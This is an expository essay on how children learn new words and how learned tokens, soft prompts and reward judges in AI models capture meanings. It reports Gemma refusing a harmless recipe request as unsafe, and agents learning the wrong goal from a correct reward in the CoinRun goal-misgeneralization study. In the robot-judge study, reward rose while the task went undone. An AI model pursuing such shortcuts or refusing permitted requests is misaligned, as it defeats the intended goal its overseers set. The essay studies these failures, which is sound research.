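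Some fast mappings do last. Markson and Bloom (1997) taught three- and four-year-olds the made-up word "koba" for an unfamiliar object during a game, and many could still pick out the koba a month later. The children remembered which object the experimenter's uncle had given her about as well as they remembered the name, so good memory for new words may not depend on an ability specific to words.

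Horst and Samuelson (2008) got a very different result with two-year-olds. They put an unfamiliar object beside two familiar ones and asked the children for it using a made-up word. The children usually chose correctly, but five minutes later, when they had to find the same object among other recently named ones, they did no better than chance. The children remembered more when the experimenter also held up the object and named it.

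The children's ages probably explain part of the difference, but the way they found the right object may also matter. Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, list Markson and Bloom's study among those in which the correct object was the only one present. In Horst and Samuelson's task, a child who knew "cup" and "shoe" could find the third object by elimination, without learning anything about the new word. A language model can succeed in a similar way. Llama still chose the right word for a sentence, based on the sentence's topic, after Wang and colleagues had deleted the word.

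Other work separates choosing the right object from remembering its name. Bion and colleagues (2013) found that two-year-olds could identify the object a new word referred to but showed no memory of the pairing, while children six months older showed only a fragile memory of it. Munro, Baker and colleagues (2012) report in *Why word learning is not fast* that children rarely retain such words for even five minutes.

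A child can also retain one part of a word's meaning without the rest. In an experiment by Yuan and Fisher that Swingley describes, 28-month-olds watched two women talk about events that were not shown. Some children heard the verb with an object, as in "Jim is gonna blick the cat", and others heard it without one, as in "she was blicking". A day or two later, the children watched two scenes side by side while a voice told them to find blicking. Those who had heard the verb with an object looked more at the scene with two participants, so they had stored how many participants blicking involved without knowing what the action was.

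Carey (2011), in *Beyond Fast Mapping*, discusses the long process by which children get from such fragments to the adult meaning. She says it takes so long because there are very many possible meanings to choose from, and because the child sometimes lacks the concepts needed to build the right one. Swingley mentions her example of number words. On this view, a child who learns "seven" has to construct a new concept instead of attaching the word to an old one.

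### Finding the feature behind a name

To find out which feature a child has attached to a name, an experimenter needs test objects that share some features with the named object but not others. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) showed two- and three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object and called it a "dax". They then asked about objects that shared its shape, its size or its texture, but not all three. These objects are contrast cases, because which of them count as a "dax" depends on which feature the word stands for.

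Even the two-year-olds mostly extended the name to objects of the same shape, and the preference was stronger in older participants. It was weaker when the experimenters didn't use a name and just asked which objects went together. So the children seemed to expect objects with the same name to have the same shape, and were not just choosing the feature that stood out most to them.

In the earlier two-number example, we could use the same design to find both numbers by testing one item that has only the intended concept and another that has only the shortcut. Items with both features give only the sum of the two numbers.

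However, the test separates only the features that the experimenters chose to vary. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that objects of the same kind tend to have the same shape, so a child who takes "dax" to name a kind of thing may use shape to recognize that kind. Shape would then be a shortcut feature. To tell whether the child has learned the word for the kind or for the shape, experimenters would need another contrast case, such as a dax crushed out of shape.

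A preference for shape would also have misled the children who heard "chromium", since the trays differed in colour, but the words "not the red one" indicated that colour mattered. Heibeck and Markman (1987), in *Word learning in children*, extended this design to words for shapes and textures. They introduced each new word to children aged two to four by contrasting it with a familiar word of the same type, then tested which type of word the children took it to be. According to Xu and Tenenbaum's summary, children could use such contrasts for shape and texture as well as colour.

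The rejected answers in neologism learning narrow down a new word's meaning by contrast, much as "not the red one" does for a child. In both cases, the meaning stays ambiguous if the contrasted examples differ in more than one way. If the olive and red trays also differed in size, the child could take the new word to mean either a color or a size.

### Why three Dalmatians mean more than one

Children often hear only examples of what a word does apply to. Xu and Tenenbaum argue that hearing more of these examples helps children work out what the word means, even if the examples are all alike. If "fep" meant dogs in general, it would be an odd coincidence if the first three examples were all Dalmatians.

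They make this exact with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a meaning h after seeing the examples X is proportional to

p(X | h) · p(h).

Here p(h) is how plausible the meaning was beforehand, and p(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if the meaning is right. Suppose the n examples are a random sample of the things the word covers. If h covers |h| things, each one has a 1/|h| chance of being picked each time, so

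p(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n,

or 0 if any example falls outside h. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

If "dog" covers ten times as many things as "Dalmatian", one Dalmatian as an example favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1, and three favour it by 1,000 to 1. People also tend to expect a new name to refer to an everyday category such as dogs. Suppose a learner starts by thinking "dog" is 20 times as plausible as "Dalmatian". After one example, "dog" is still favoured by 2 to 1, so the learner thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a terrier is a fep. After three, "Dalmatian" is favoured by 50 to 1, and the chance for the terrier drops to about 2%.

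Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on adults and children. In the adult version, 22 people helped Mr. Frog, a puppet who spoke another language, find more of what he wanted among 24 photographs. They saw either one labelled example or three. The examples were animals, vegetables or vehicles. Sets of three could be nearly identical (three Dalmatians), of one everyday kind (three different dogs) or more varied (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig).

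After seeing one example of a new word, adults picked 76% of the other items of the same everyday kind, such as other breeds of dog. They picked 9% of those items after three nearly identical examples, and 91% after three different members of the same kind. After three examples as varied as a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, they also picked 87% of the more distant matches, such as a bee or a bear.

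Two older explanations of word learning do not easily account for the drop from 76% to 9%. If children learn by crossing out meanings that an example contradicts, extra Dalmatians should make no difference, because none of them contradicts "dog". If they learn by associating words with features, the examples should not favor "Dalmatian" over "dog", because every example had both features.

Fitting a token can produce the same narrowing, because a language model's loss depends on how widely the token spreads probability over possible answers. The toy example with two numbers was too simple to show this. Suppose a question has 100 equally good brief answers, 10 of them blunt, and the training answer is always blunt. A token that means "brief" gives that answer a probability of 1/100, for a loss of 4.6. A token that means "brief and blunt" gives it 1/10, for a loss of 2.3.

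The narrower meaning therefore fits better, even if people wanted the broader one. The size principle leads to the right meaning only when the examples are a fair sample of the concept. If people happened to collect only blunt answers, more blunt answers would make a Bayesian learner more confident in the wrong meaning.

Prior expectations keep this narrowing from going too far. Xu and Tenenbaum note that a learner who considered every possible set of objects equally plausible would always conclude that the word covered exactly the examples seen so far. The equivalent for a learned token is a model memorising the token's training text.

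### Does the narrowing depend on seeing the examples together?

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected a simpler cause. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown the three examples side by side, which makes it easy to compare them and notice small shared details, such as a dark patch near the stem of each green pepper. Spencer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 58 adults, showing the examples one at a time in two of their three versions. The table gives the share of other items of the same everyday kind that people picked.

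| Experiment | Presentation of the similar examples | After one example | After several similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | Three together | 76% | 9% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children | Three together | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, 1 | Three together | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, 2 | Three in turn, in different places | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer and colleagues, 3 | Six in turn, in one place | 40% | 52% |

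When people saw the examples one at a time, they no longer narrowed the word's meaning. They applied the word more broadly after three examples than after one. After six, the difference was not significant, although the size principle would favour the narrow meaning by a million to one in the Dalmatian example. Spencer and colleagues point out that people rarely see several Dalmatians at once outside the laboratory, so the principle may explain little everyday word learning.

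Later experiments mostly support Xu and Tenenbaum on this point. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, tested 511 people online and found the narrowing whether the examples appeared together or one at a time. *Still Suspicious* reports 12 experiments with 600 people that reproduced both sets of results. The order of the trials affected the results, but the timing of the examples made little difference.

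Spencer and colleagues had also changed that order. In their second experiment, everyone saw the trials with three similar examples before those with one. They concluded from two supplementary experiments that this change was harmless, but the figures were 25% after one example against 17% after three in one experiment, and 16% against 11% in the other. These gaps are far smaller than the 38-point gap in their first experiment, which fits the explanation in *Still Suspicious*. Someone who has already seen three Dalmatians called feps may interpret a single labelled Dalmatian differently.

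Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, still favour an explanation based on attention and memory. They gave the Bayesian model an extra option, in which the learner doesn't treat further examples as independent samples. The likelihood is then 1/|h| however many examples there are. This change could explain why narrowing disappears, but not why people generalised more broadly after three examples than after one. Their own model, which simulates how groups of neurons represent objects close together in space and time, fitted Spencer and colleagues' data better.

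Whichever explanation is right, people take account of both what the examples have in common and how someone came to present them.

### Names or fetching routines

Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004) tested whether a dog could learn words as children do. They found that Rico, a border collie, could fetch more than 200 items by name. When they put a new item among familiar ones and asked for it with an unfamiliar word, he usually brought the new one. When they asked for it again four weeks later, he brought it in three of six tests. They concluded that he had learned by fast mapping.

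*Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier* is more careful and puts "retention" in quotation marks when describing this result. Rico had already fetched the item once, so he may have favoured it regardless of the word. The experimenters could have tested this by asking for it a month later with a different unfamiliar word. If he had brought the same item just as often, he would have remembered the object but not its name.

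In 2004 the psychologist Paul Bloom asked whether the dog Rico understood names at all. A child who knows "sock" can use the word in a request, a question or a remark about a sock that isn't there. Rico had learned his words in a game of fetch, so for him "sock" might mean "fetch the sock", and more fetching trials couldn't rule that out. Likewise, if a new token is always trained inside "Give me a ⟨new token⟩ answer", testing it in that sentence can't show whether it has a meaning apart from the request.

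Pilley and Reid (2011) tested this with Chaser, another border collie, who learned the names of 1,022 objects over three years. They combined the names with commands to take an object, touch it with her nose or put a paw on it. Chaser did the right thing to the right object, so the name and the action were separate for her. If each name had been a fetching routine, she should have fetched the object whatever the command. Tests that combine learned tokens with "not" or with each other follow the same logic.

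Chaser also learned words for categories. "Toy" covered the objects she was allowed to play with but not similar household items, so she couldn't have learned the word from appearance alone. These results answer the narrow question about fetching routines, but they don't show that she could understand a name outside commands, such as in a remark about an absent toy.

*Fast mapping in hominids* compares humans with gorillas and orangutans, using a test that needs no fetching. The researchers paired new sounds with new objects and measured whether participants looked longer at the right object when they heard its sound. Only humans did, and only when the background stayed the same during learning. The number of trials implies that just five people took part, so the result about backgrounds needs repeating. Varied backgrounds help in textual inversion, but they may distract a person who is trying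 to notice which object goes with a sound.

### The same tests on vision-language models

Researchers have also given these tests to neural networks, usually by introducing a made-up name in the prompt. Older image classifiers tended to rely on texture where people rely on shape. More recent vision-language models behave more like people, though not in every respect.

Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, photographed ten simple shapes in four colours. They tested models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on both pictures and written descriptions of these objects. In one test, a green cube was called a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. Its answer showed whether it had attached the names to shape (dax) or colour (fep).

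The models generally favoured shape. In both tests that involved naming, they did so more strongly with pictures than with text. In text, they also tended to favour whichever feature came first, so "color red and shape cube" drew them more towards colour than "shape cube and color red" did. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first feature as more important, as people sometimes do. The wording of a concept's examples can therefore change its apparent meaning, even when the facts stay the same.

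In another test, the models saw three objects of the same colour and shape, all given the same made-up name. When the objects were presented as text, the Anthropic and OpenAI models did not extend the name to anything that matched in only one feature. The size principle predicts this, because "red cube" is the narrowest meaning that fits three red cubes, but general caution about extending names would produce the same result.

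Following Xu and Tenenbaum, Allen and colleagues then varied the examples they gave Google's Gemini 1.5. If three daxes have the same shape but different colours, a sensible learner should conclude that colour doesn't matter. The model relied somewhat more on shape in that case, but the overall pattern was noisy. When both features varied, the model extended the name surprisingly little. This is weak evidence that the model uses variety among examples as people do.

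Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared five vision-language models with people. They made pictures of 90 things, each with a made-up name: 30 familiar things, 30 combinations of familiar things (such as a boar and a toaster) and 30 entirely new things. They then altered every picture in up to 20 steps along one dimension at a time, for example by deforming the shape, removing parts, changing the texture or adding an unsuitable background. The models rated from 1 to 7 whether the altered thing could still have the same name, and 30 people did the same for 800 pairs of pictures.

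Largely the same changes lowered people's and models' ratings. Adding or removing parts and deforming the shape lowered them most, while a new background made almost no difference to the models' ratings. But the models extended the names much further. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, which means "somewhat disagree", while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

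Some of that generosity has little to do with the names. Tür and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same name. In 30% of cases it answered 6, "agree". Without this check, its high ratings for altered objects could have passed for a broad understanding of the new word. (The pictures were imperfect too. The researchers inspected 100 of the more complex alterations and judged 18% unsuitable.)

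The models also had trouble with new names for familiar things. When the researchers called a chair a "blomwich" and asked for the best name for a picture of it, the models often answered "chair". They used the made-up names most for entirely new objects. Children, too, tend not to give a second name to something they can already name. An existing word can therefore compete with a new one in a model, much as old meanings interfered when Eisenschlos and colleagues gave familiar words new definitions.

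In all of these experiments, the models received each new name in a prompt, without fitting a vector or changing the model. Their preference for shape therefore doesn't imply that a token fitted to photographs will stand for an object's shape. Such a token can encode an orange wall in the photographs even if the frozen model would ignore the wall when given the object's name in a prompt. To test how closely the two methods agree, an experiment could give one vision-language model the same photographs twice, once in a prompt and once as training examples for a token.

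### Where the comparison breaks down

A child's understanding of a new word and a fitted vector both have to generalize from a few examples, but they are learned differently. A child hears the word from someone who is trying to communicate, and can use the speaker's gaze, the situation and remarks such as "not the red one" to work out what the speaker means. Gradient descent uses only the examples and the loss. It also passes over the same examples many times, whereas the children in Carey and Bartlett's first round heard one request.

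A two-year-old may forget a new name within five minutes, but a saved embedding doesn't change. If a learned token stops working, the surrounding text or the rest of the model has changed, so studies of children's forgetting have no direct counterpart in models. Those studies are more useful for showing that a learner can choose correctly without having learned the word.

If Carey is right, children also build new concepts over months or years as they learn number words. A single vector can't add concepts to a frozen model in this way, so a token that captures a concept only partially may stay that way however long the training lasts. A child who treats "chromium" as a synonym of green, by contrast, can still learn the difference.

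Learned tokens are in some ways easier to study than words learned by children. Carey and Bartlett's tests included the word "chromium", so the children had heard it five times by the end of the second round of requests, including twice in the first round of tests. Asking a model about a learned token doesn't change the token's embedding, and researchers can ask thousands of questions. They can also train the token again from a different starting word or with one feature of the examples changed, which isn't possible with a child who has already learned the word.

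## When a learned vector serves as a goal

People mostly use learned tokens under supervision. Someone asks for a "~short" answer, reads it, and keeps it or tries again, much as a teacher notices when a child misunderstands the word "chromium" and brings the wrong tray. The token only has to produce something useful, because a person still judges the result.

A learned token's meaning matters more if people use the token to define a system's goal or score the system's work. They then rely on the token instead of comparing each result with the intended concept.

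### Requests and objectives

*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) distinguishes between prompts and rewards for robots that learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. If the task is to open a drawer, the reward is 1 when the drawer ends up open and 0 otherwise, whatever prompt the robot received. "Pull the handle toward you" is therefore as good a prompt as "open the drawer" if it gets the drawer open. A prompt can be useful even if it describes the task badly, but a reward that describes the task badly trains the robot to do something else.

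In the two-number example, suppose a token for brief answers has settled at (1, 1), half brevity and half bluntness. When the token is used as a request, the model's answers are blunt but still brief. If it is used as a score instead, a brief, polite answer and a long, blunt one both get 1. A system trained to raise this score can therefore become blunter without becoming any briefer. A system that searches widely for high scores will also find errors that ordinary requests rarely expose.

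### Fitting a vector to a few demonstrations

In *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling*, Netanyahu and colleagues (2024) came close to using a learned vector as a goal. They first trained a model on recordings of behaviour, each paired with a vector that described the task. Given such a vector and a starting state, the model generates the states that follow, such as the path of a car. It does this by removing noise, like the image generators used for textual inversion.

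They then froze the model and gave it a few demonstrations of a new task without a description. Fitting ran backwards from the behaviour to a description that would make the model generate it, hence the name inverse generative modelling. They usually fitted two vectors, c₁ and c₂, along with their weights, ω₁ and ω₂. The model's estimate of the noise was

ε̂ = ε_θ(∅) + Σ_k ω_k · [ε_θ(c_k) − ε_θ(∅)],

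where ε_θ(∅) is its estimate with no description and each bracket is the change that one vector makes. The fitting reduced the squared error between ε̂ and the true noise. Each vector stands in for a whole task description, so it isn't a token that people could put in a sentence.

In the tasks that required action, a separate planner chose actions to reach the generated states. The vectors thus set what the system pursued, although it imitated likely behaviour instead of searching for the highest score.

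| Domain | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging three shapes | Put one shape above or to the right of another | Diagonals, or all three shapes on a circle | 82% |
| Moving to one of two objects | Go to a given colour or a given shape | Go to a red bowl, a purple cone and so on | 73% |
| Human motion | Walking, running, marching and many others | Jumping jacks, chopping wood, breaststroke | 80% |
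| Simulated driving | Highway, exit, merging, intersection | Roundabout | 24% |
| Robot arm | Push a disc across a table, place it on a book | Push the disc across a book | 55% |

All results except the shape results come from new starting states. The figure for human motion is how often five people agreed that the generated movement showed the action.

With the shapes, the fitted vectors did far better than written descriptions of the new tasks, which succeeded only 20% of the time. For moving to an object, the advantage was small. A written description reached 63%, while the fitted vectors reached 73% with the best of five settings for the weights and 63% to 67% with the other four. A model that copied the demonstrators' next steps reached 46%, about the same as choosing an object at random.

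A slightly wrong goal can lead a robot to act on the wrong object. When Netanyahu and colleagues reused the description for pushing the disc across a table, the robot succeeded 15% of the time and often pushed the book instead.

Results were weakest on tasks unlike the familiar ones. Attempts to arrange the shapes on a circle succeeded 44% of the time. On the roundabout, the car crashed in 32% of trials, even though the planner rejected actions that led to a crash in its simulation. Fitting one vector instead of two lowered success from 77% to 49% on the new shape tasks and from 24% to 14% on the roundabout.

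The two vectors didn't always divide a task sensibly. For a line of three shapes, one vector mostly produced the first relation and the other mostly produced the second. But when the task was to put a square to the right of a circle and a triangle above it, one vector produced both relations fairly often (90% and 60%) and the other almost never produced either.

Some of the demonstrations used well-chosen contrasts. When the target was a red bowl, the other object was always either red or a bowl, so neither "go to red" nor "go to the bowl" would fit both kinds of scene. The diagonal tasks were less informative because every demonstration put the two shapes on the same line across the board, and the test also required them to be near that line. A vector that meant "put them on this line" would have passed without capturing the general relation.

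### A token for Gemma's own "good"

The people who chose these demonstrations knew what they wanted the vectors to mean, whereas Hewitt and colleagues, in their position paper, fitted a token to one of the model's own concepts. They had Gemma write several answers to each instruction and score them all. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and in training they asked for a response "you think is ⟨new token⟩".

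When asked for an "extremely ⟨new token⟩" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive, richly worded one whose ingredients for the ladyfingers began with 250 grams of ladyfingers. When asked for an "extremely not ⟨new token⟩" recipe, Gemma refused on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes, although the token had never occurred with "not" in training. Gemma rated 50 samples of each kind of answer, giving the "extremely" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" answers 3.2.

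The gap between 3.8 and 3.2 is weak evidence that the token captured Gemma's idea of quality. Gemma tends to give a score of 4, so its ordinary answers might score as well as 3.8. Refusals often received the lowest scores, so the token may well have learned to mean only "answer the question," which could produce the whole gap. Leaving refusals out of the training pairs would test this.

A token could match Gemma's scores perfectly and still not match a person's idea of a good answer. If Gemma scores effusive prose too highly, a token fitted to those scores will encode the same preference, and a closer fit won't remove it.

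Hewitt and colleagues suggest handling such differences in the wording of a request. If Gemma's "good" answers differed from a person's only in being longer, the person could ask for ⟨new token⟩ answers and add "make them short". But someone has to notice the difference first, and if the token were a training objective, the system would already be learning to write longer answers by then.

They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. Their example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, a surprising move that may have rested on a concept human players lacked. AlphaGo won the game, which gave people a reason to take the move seriously. An essay or a piece of advice often has no independent result like a win, so people who dislike it may be unable to tell whether the machine's standard is better than theirs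 or just different.

### Tokens that label quality

Developers have more often given a token a meaning such as "good" by labelling text with it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small language models from scratch on text with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code. The marker depended on whether an automatic score reached a threshold. In one experiment, a toxicity classifier gave the scores. Text that the model generated after the "good" marker had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model with ordinary training.

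The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results. The improvement therefore shows that "good" came to mean text the classifier rates as harmless, including any harmful text it misses. In another experiment, the scorer counted instances of personal information, which included all names of people, places and organisations. A sentence about the history of Paris would score worse under this rule, although it reveals nothing private.

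These markers differ from learned tokens because the whole model was trained along with them. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes adding them to an existing model. Their embeddings start as the average of the existing embeddings plus a little noise, and further training adapts the model to them, so a label's embedding may reveal little about its effect. Africa and Holmes conclude that the protection their labels gave against reckless advice lies in the retrained model's activations, not in the token's embedding.

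A marker at the start of a text works as a request. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also uses a marker's probability as a score. During training, the method scatters a warning tag through text that a classifier has flagged as unsafe, and never through other text. During generation, a search procedure avoids continuations that make the tag likely. If flagged text often contained medical terms, the procedure could also steer the model away from harmless medical advice.

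In *LaSeR* (2025), a model scores its own answer by the log-probability it assigns to one chosen token immediately after the answer. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gives this token a probability of about e⁻²⁸ after almost any question and answer, so training has to create a useful connection between the token's probability and the answer's quality.

The closest case to a deployed system is training on human preferences, in which a separate reward model scores each answer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) explains that the reward model usually outputs its score at the token that ends the text. It also cites the researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that OpenAI's newer GPT systems use a special reward token for this. Such a token marks where the score appears, but the reward model's other parameters determine how answers are scored. None of these studies describes a deployed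 system whose objective depends on one learned token, but they are research papers, and companies may not publish such details.

### Prompts that score pictures and robots

Work on pictures comes closer to a learned token as an objective, because the model that does the scoring can stay frozen. Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Prompt Learning for Unsupervised Backlit Image Enhancement*, wanted to correct photographs taken against the light. They fitted two soft prompts of 16 vectors each, so that CLIP would match one with 384 well-lit photographs and the other with 380 backlit ones. They then trained a second network to correct photographs by lowering

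L = exp(cos(I, N)) / [exp(cos(I, N)) + exp(cos(I, P))],

where I is CLIP's vector for the corrected picture, and N and P are its vectors for the backlit and well-lit prompts. A second loss kept the content close to the original.

The first prompts could distinguish the two sets of photographs but sometimes missed finer differences between well-lit photographs and the network's own results. Liang and colleagues therefore refitted the prompts using those results, trained the network further, and repeated the cycle. A good objective needed these results for contrast, and they did not exist until training had begun. On a measure of closeness to photographers' retouched versions, the network's pictures scored 21.6, compared with 16.6 for the untouched photographs and 14.7 for pictures produced with a fixed prompt.

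The backlit and well-lit photographs also differed in subject, which offered a shortcut for telling them apart. Most of the backlit ones showed Chinese cities or people, while many of the well-lit ones showed nature. In *RAVE*, Gaintseva, Benning and Slabaugh (2024) used the same two collections but computed their target vector instead of fitting it, by subtracting the average CLIP vector of the backlit photographs from that of the well-lit ones. The words closest to the resulting vector included "wildlifewednesday" and "southafrica", and the words farthest from it included "busan" and "beijing". When they used pairs that showed the same scene in both kinds of light, the farthest words included "silhouette", "darkness" and "shadow".

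Nearest words can mislead, but a second result supports this reading. Gaintseva and colleagues removed the part of the vector that pointed from cities to nature and trained again on the same photographs. The closeness score rose from 20.4 to 21.4. The damage from the shortcut may have been modest because the network could adjust only the light. A network that could change what a picture shows might have raised its score by adding trees.

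*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that robot rewards based on the similarity between an image and a task description are often noisy and depend heavily on the wording. *TOPReward* (2026) instead prompts a vision-language model with a video of the robot and a question about whether the robot has completed the instruction. The reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to the word "True".

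Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, show how such a judge can fail. They had a frozen vision-language model decide from video whether a robot had fitted a nut in place. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often gave credit too early, for instance when a robot had only picked up the object.

Their remedy fits the wording of the instruction to a few expert demonstrations. A second model proposes new wordings, and the search keeps a wording if it improves

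(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 · (share of finished clips accepted).

For a task that involved moving a can, the best wording reduced the share of unfinished clips that were falsely rewarded from 26.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of finished clips that the model recognised from 100% to 68.8%. Together, these changes raised the objective from 0.749 to 1.007. A wording that made the model reject every clip would score almost as high, at 1.000, so the researchers ran the search ten times and kept the best result. Robots trained with the new wordings did much better in simulation. A real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as one whose reward came from a hand-written test.

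These instructions use ordinary words, but reading them doesn't always reveal why they work. Gumbsch and colleagues report that a successful instruction may describe a blue stick as "red", apparently because the gripper makes it look red to the model. Correcting the colour might make the reward worse.

The unfinished clips all came from the early parts of successful attempts, so the search never had to rule out bad endings that an expert wouldn't produce, such as a nut lying beside its peg. *Adapt2Reward* (2024) adds videos of failed attempts and fits learnable prompts to the patterns of failure in them.

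### A coin at the end of every level

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The experiment trained a whole policy, the network that chooses the agent's actions, rather than a learned token.

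The agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided obstacles competently, so its skill had carried over to the new levels but the intended goal had not.

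Counting coins could have hidden the problem. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected 59.13% of the randomly placed coins, but mostly ones that happened to be on its way. A baseline agent collected 55.50%, and the trained agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Contrast cases in training, where the goal was not in its usual place, helped considerably. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

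It can be hard to guess which shortcut a system will take. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, whereas children who learn a name for an object usually extend it to objects of the same shape.

The CoinRun agent also had a critic, a part that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, much as a learned score would. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Yet when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic and the policy had learned different shortcuts from the same correct reward.

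If a learned token supplied the reward, the token itself could encode a shortcut, as well as the policy. A token fitted to pictures of completed levels might represent the wall instead of the coin. Even if it represented the coin, the policy could still learn to run to the right. Moving the coin would expose either error, but telling them apart would require separate records of the token's scores and the agent's path.

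## What the cases share, and how a learned meaning could be checked

The learned tokens and the CoinRun agent all did well on material like their training examples, and people found out what each had captured only by using it in some other way. The table compares eight tokens or soft prompts with the agent.

| Case | Training material | What it captured | Test that revealed this | What the test could not detect |
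|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot token, Perera and colleagues | A few photographs | The teapot's look, for drawing only | Telling its photographs from those of ordinary teapots | Whether a token that passes relies on the teapot or on its surroundings |
| SNLI soft prompts, Ramati and colleagues | Labelled sentence pairs | The task, along with words that hint at the answer | Comparing the model's description of the prompt with its errors | Whether the same part of the prompt caused both |
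| "Like" token, Hewitt and colleagues | Answers full of "like" | The habit, with an apparent trace of the starting word | Asking for synonyms | Whether the trace affects ordinary answers |
| "Likely" token, Hewitt and colleagues | Answers that a stronger model finds probable | Probably a mixture of likelihood and brevity | Asking for numerical, likely answers | What remains when answers are equally long |
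| Odd-and-even token, Berthon and colleagues | One digit operation at a time | "Do only this" | Combining it with other operations | Failures with operations outside the test |
| Request-only tokens, Africa and Holmes | Answers to "Give me a ⟨new token⟩ answer" | Mostly not a name for the concept | Asking which answers show the concept | Whether the tokens work as requests |
| Hallucinations token, Sastre and Rosá | 20 definitions | Something about wrong answers | Asserting and negating it | Whether it means false answers or bad ones in general |
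| "The real McCoy", Teehan and colleagues | Three sentences | Excellence instead of authenticity | Asking for a definition | Whether the model would use the word that way |
| CoinRun agent, Langosco and colleagues | A reward for a coin at the end of each level | Running to the end | Moving the coin | Whether the agent followed the wall or just the direction |

These tests were informative because they changed the conditions. Testing the agent on a thousand more levels with the coin at the end would not have revealed its error. Each test also missed something that a different test could detect, which is a reason to use several.

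### Why the tokens captured different things

The loss explains the clearest differences. Perera and colleagues trained some tokens to reproduce photographs and others with a classification loss alone, which only required them to distinguish a particular object, such as one teapot, from ordinary objects of its kind. The tokens trained only to classify did this perfectly. But prompts containing them ranked ordinary objects of that kind above unrelated things only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly a result of the loss, because training pushed the prompts away from ordinary teapots. It also means that a token can identify a particular teapot without conveying much about teapots in general.

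The task used to train a token can matter more than the loss formula. Africa and Holmes compared training methods in 96 pilot runs on two small Qwen models. When they used pairs of answers to build questions about the token, such as which answer showed more of the concept, 17 of 18 runs passed their recognition test. When they used the same kind of pairs as answers to a request, nearly all the tokens failed, whether the loss compared the two answers or used only the chosen one.

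Too little variety in the examples explains the odd-and-even token's fault, most of which disappeared when the same number of examples was spread over combinations of operations. It probably explains the result for "the real McCoy" too, since all three sentences described something excellent. The starting word's effect is clearest in descriptions, though it sometimes affects behaviour as well.

The frozen model limits what a learned token can do, but it can have abilities that a prompt doesn't bring out. Hewitt and colleagues put ten training examples in the prompt, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and asked the model to work out an invented word's meaning from them. Averaged over five concepts, Gemma closed 46% of the gap between its default answers and the training answers, while tokens fitted for those concepts closed 101%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, closed 96% from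 the ten examples. Gemma could evidently write the right kinds of answer, but often failed to infer from the examples which kind to give.

The rows of the table differ in all of these causes at once, so comparing them can't show how much each one contributes. Separating the causes would take experiments that change only one at a time.

### Contrast cases for suspected shortcuts

The easiest check starts before any fitting, with a list of everything the examples share besides the intended concept. People can then test each suspected shortcut with some items that have the concept without the shortcut and others that have the shortcut without the concept. For a token meant to stand for brevity, where the suspected shortcut is bluntness, they could ask the model whether brief, polite answers and long, blunt ones fit the token. They could also compare how blunt the model's answers are when it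 is prompted with the token and when it is given an ordinary request for brevity.

The number of kinds of item needed depends on how the features interact. Ten suspected shortcuts and the concept itself make eleven features. If their effects added up, as in the two-number example, eleven well-chosen kinds of item would be enough to find all the effects. But a shortcut may matter only when another is present, and testing every combination of eleven features takes 2,048 kinds of item. A reasonable compromise is to test each shortcut alone and then the pairs that often occur together.

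This check detects only the shortcuts on the list. A token can still pass by relying on one that nobody thought of, or because the grader has the same bias as the token. For example, a grader that treats bluntness as a sign of brevity will approve blunt answers even when they are long.

Removing a suspected shortcut from the training examples can also go wrong. Africa and Holmes wanted to train models on reckless sports advice that also contained historical background, using a token meant to absorb the recklessness but not the history. They tried including history equally in the reckless and safe answers of every pair, so that its presence could not distinguish the two.

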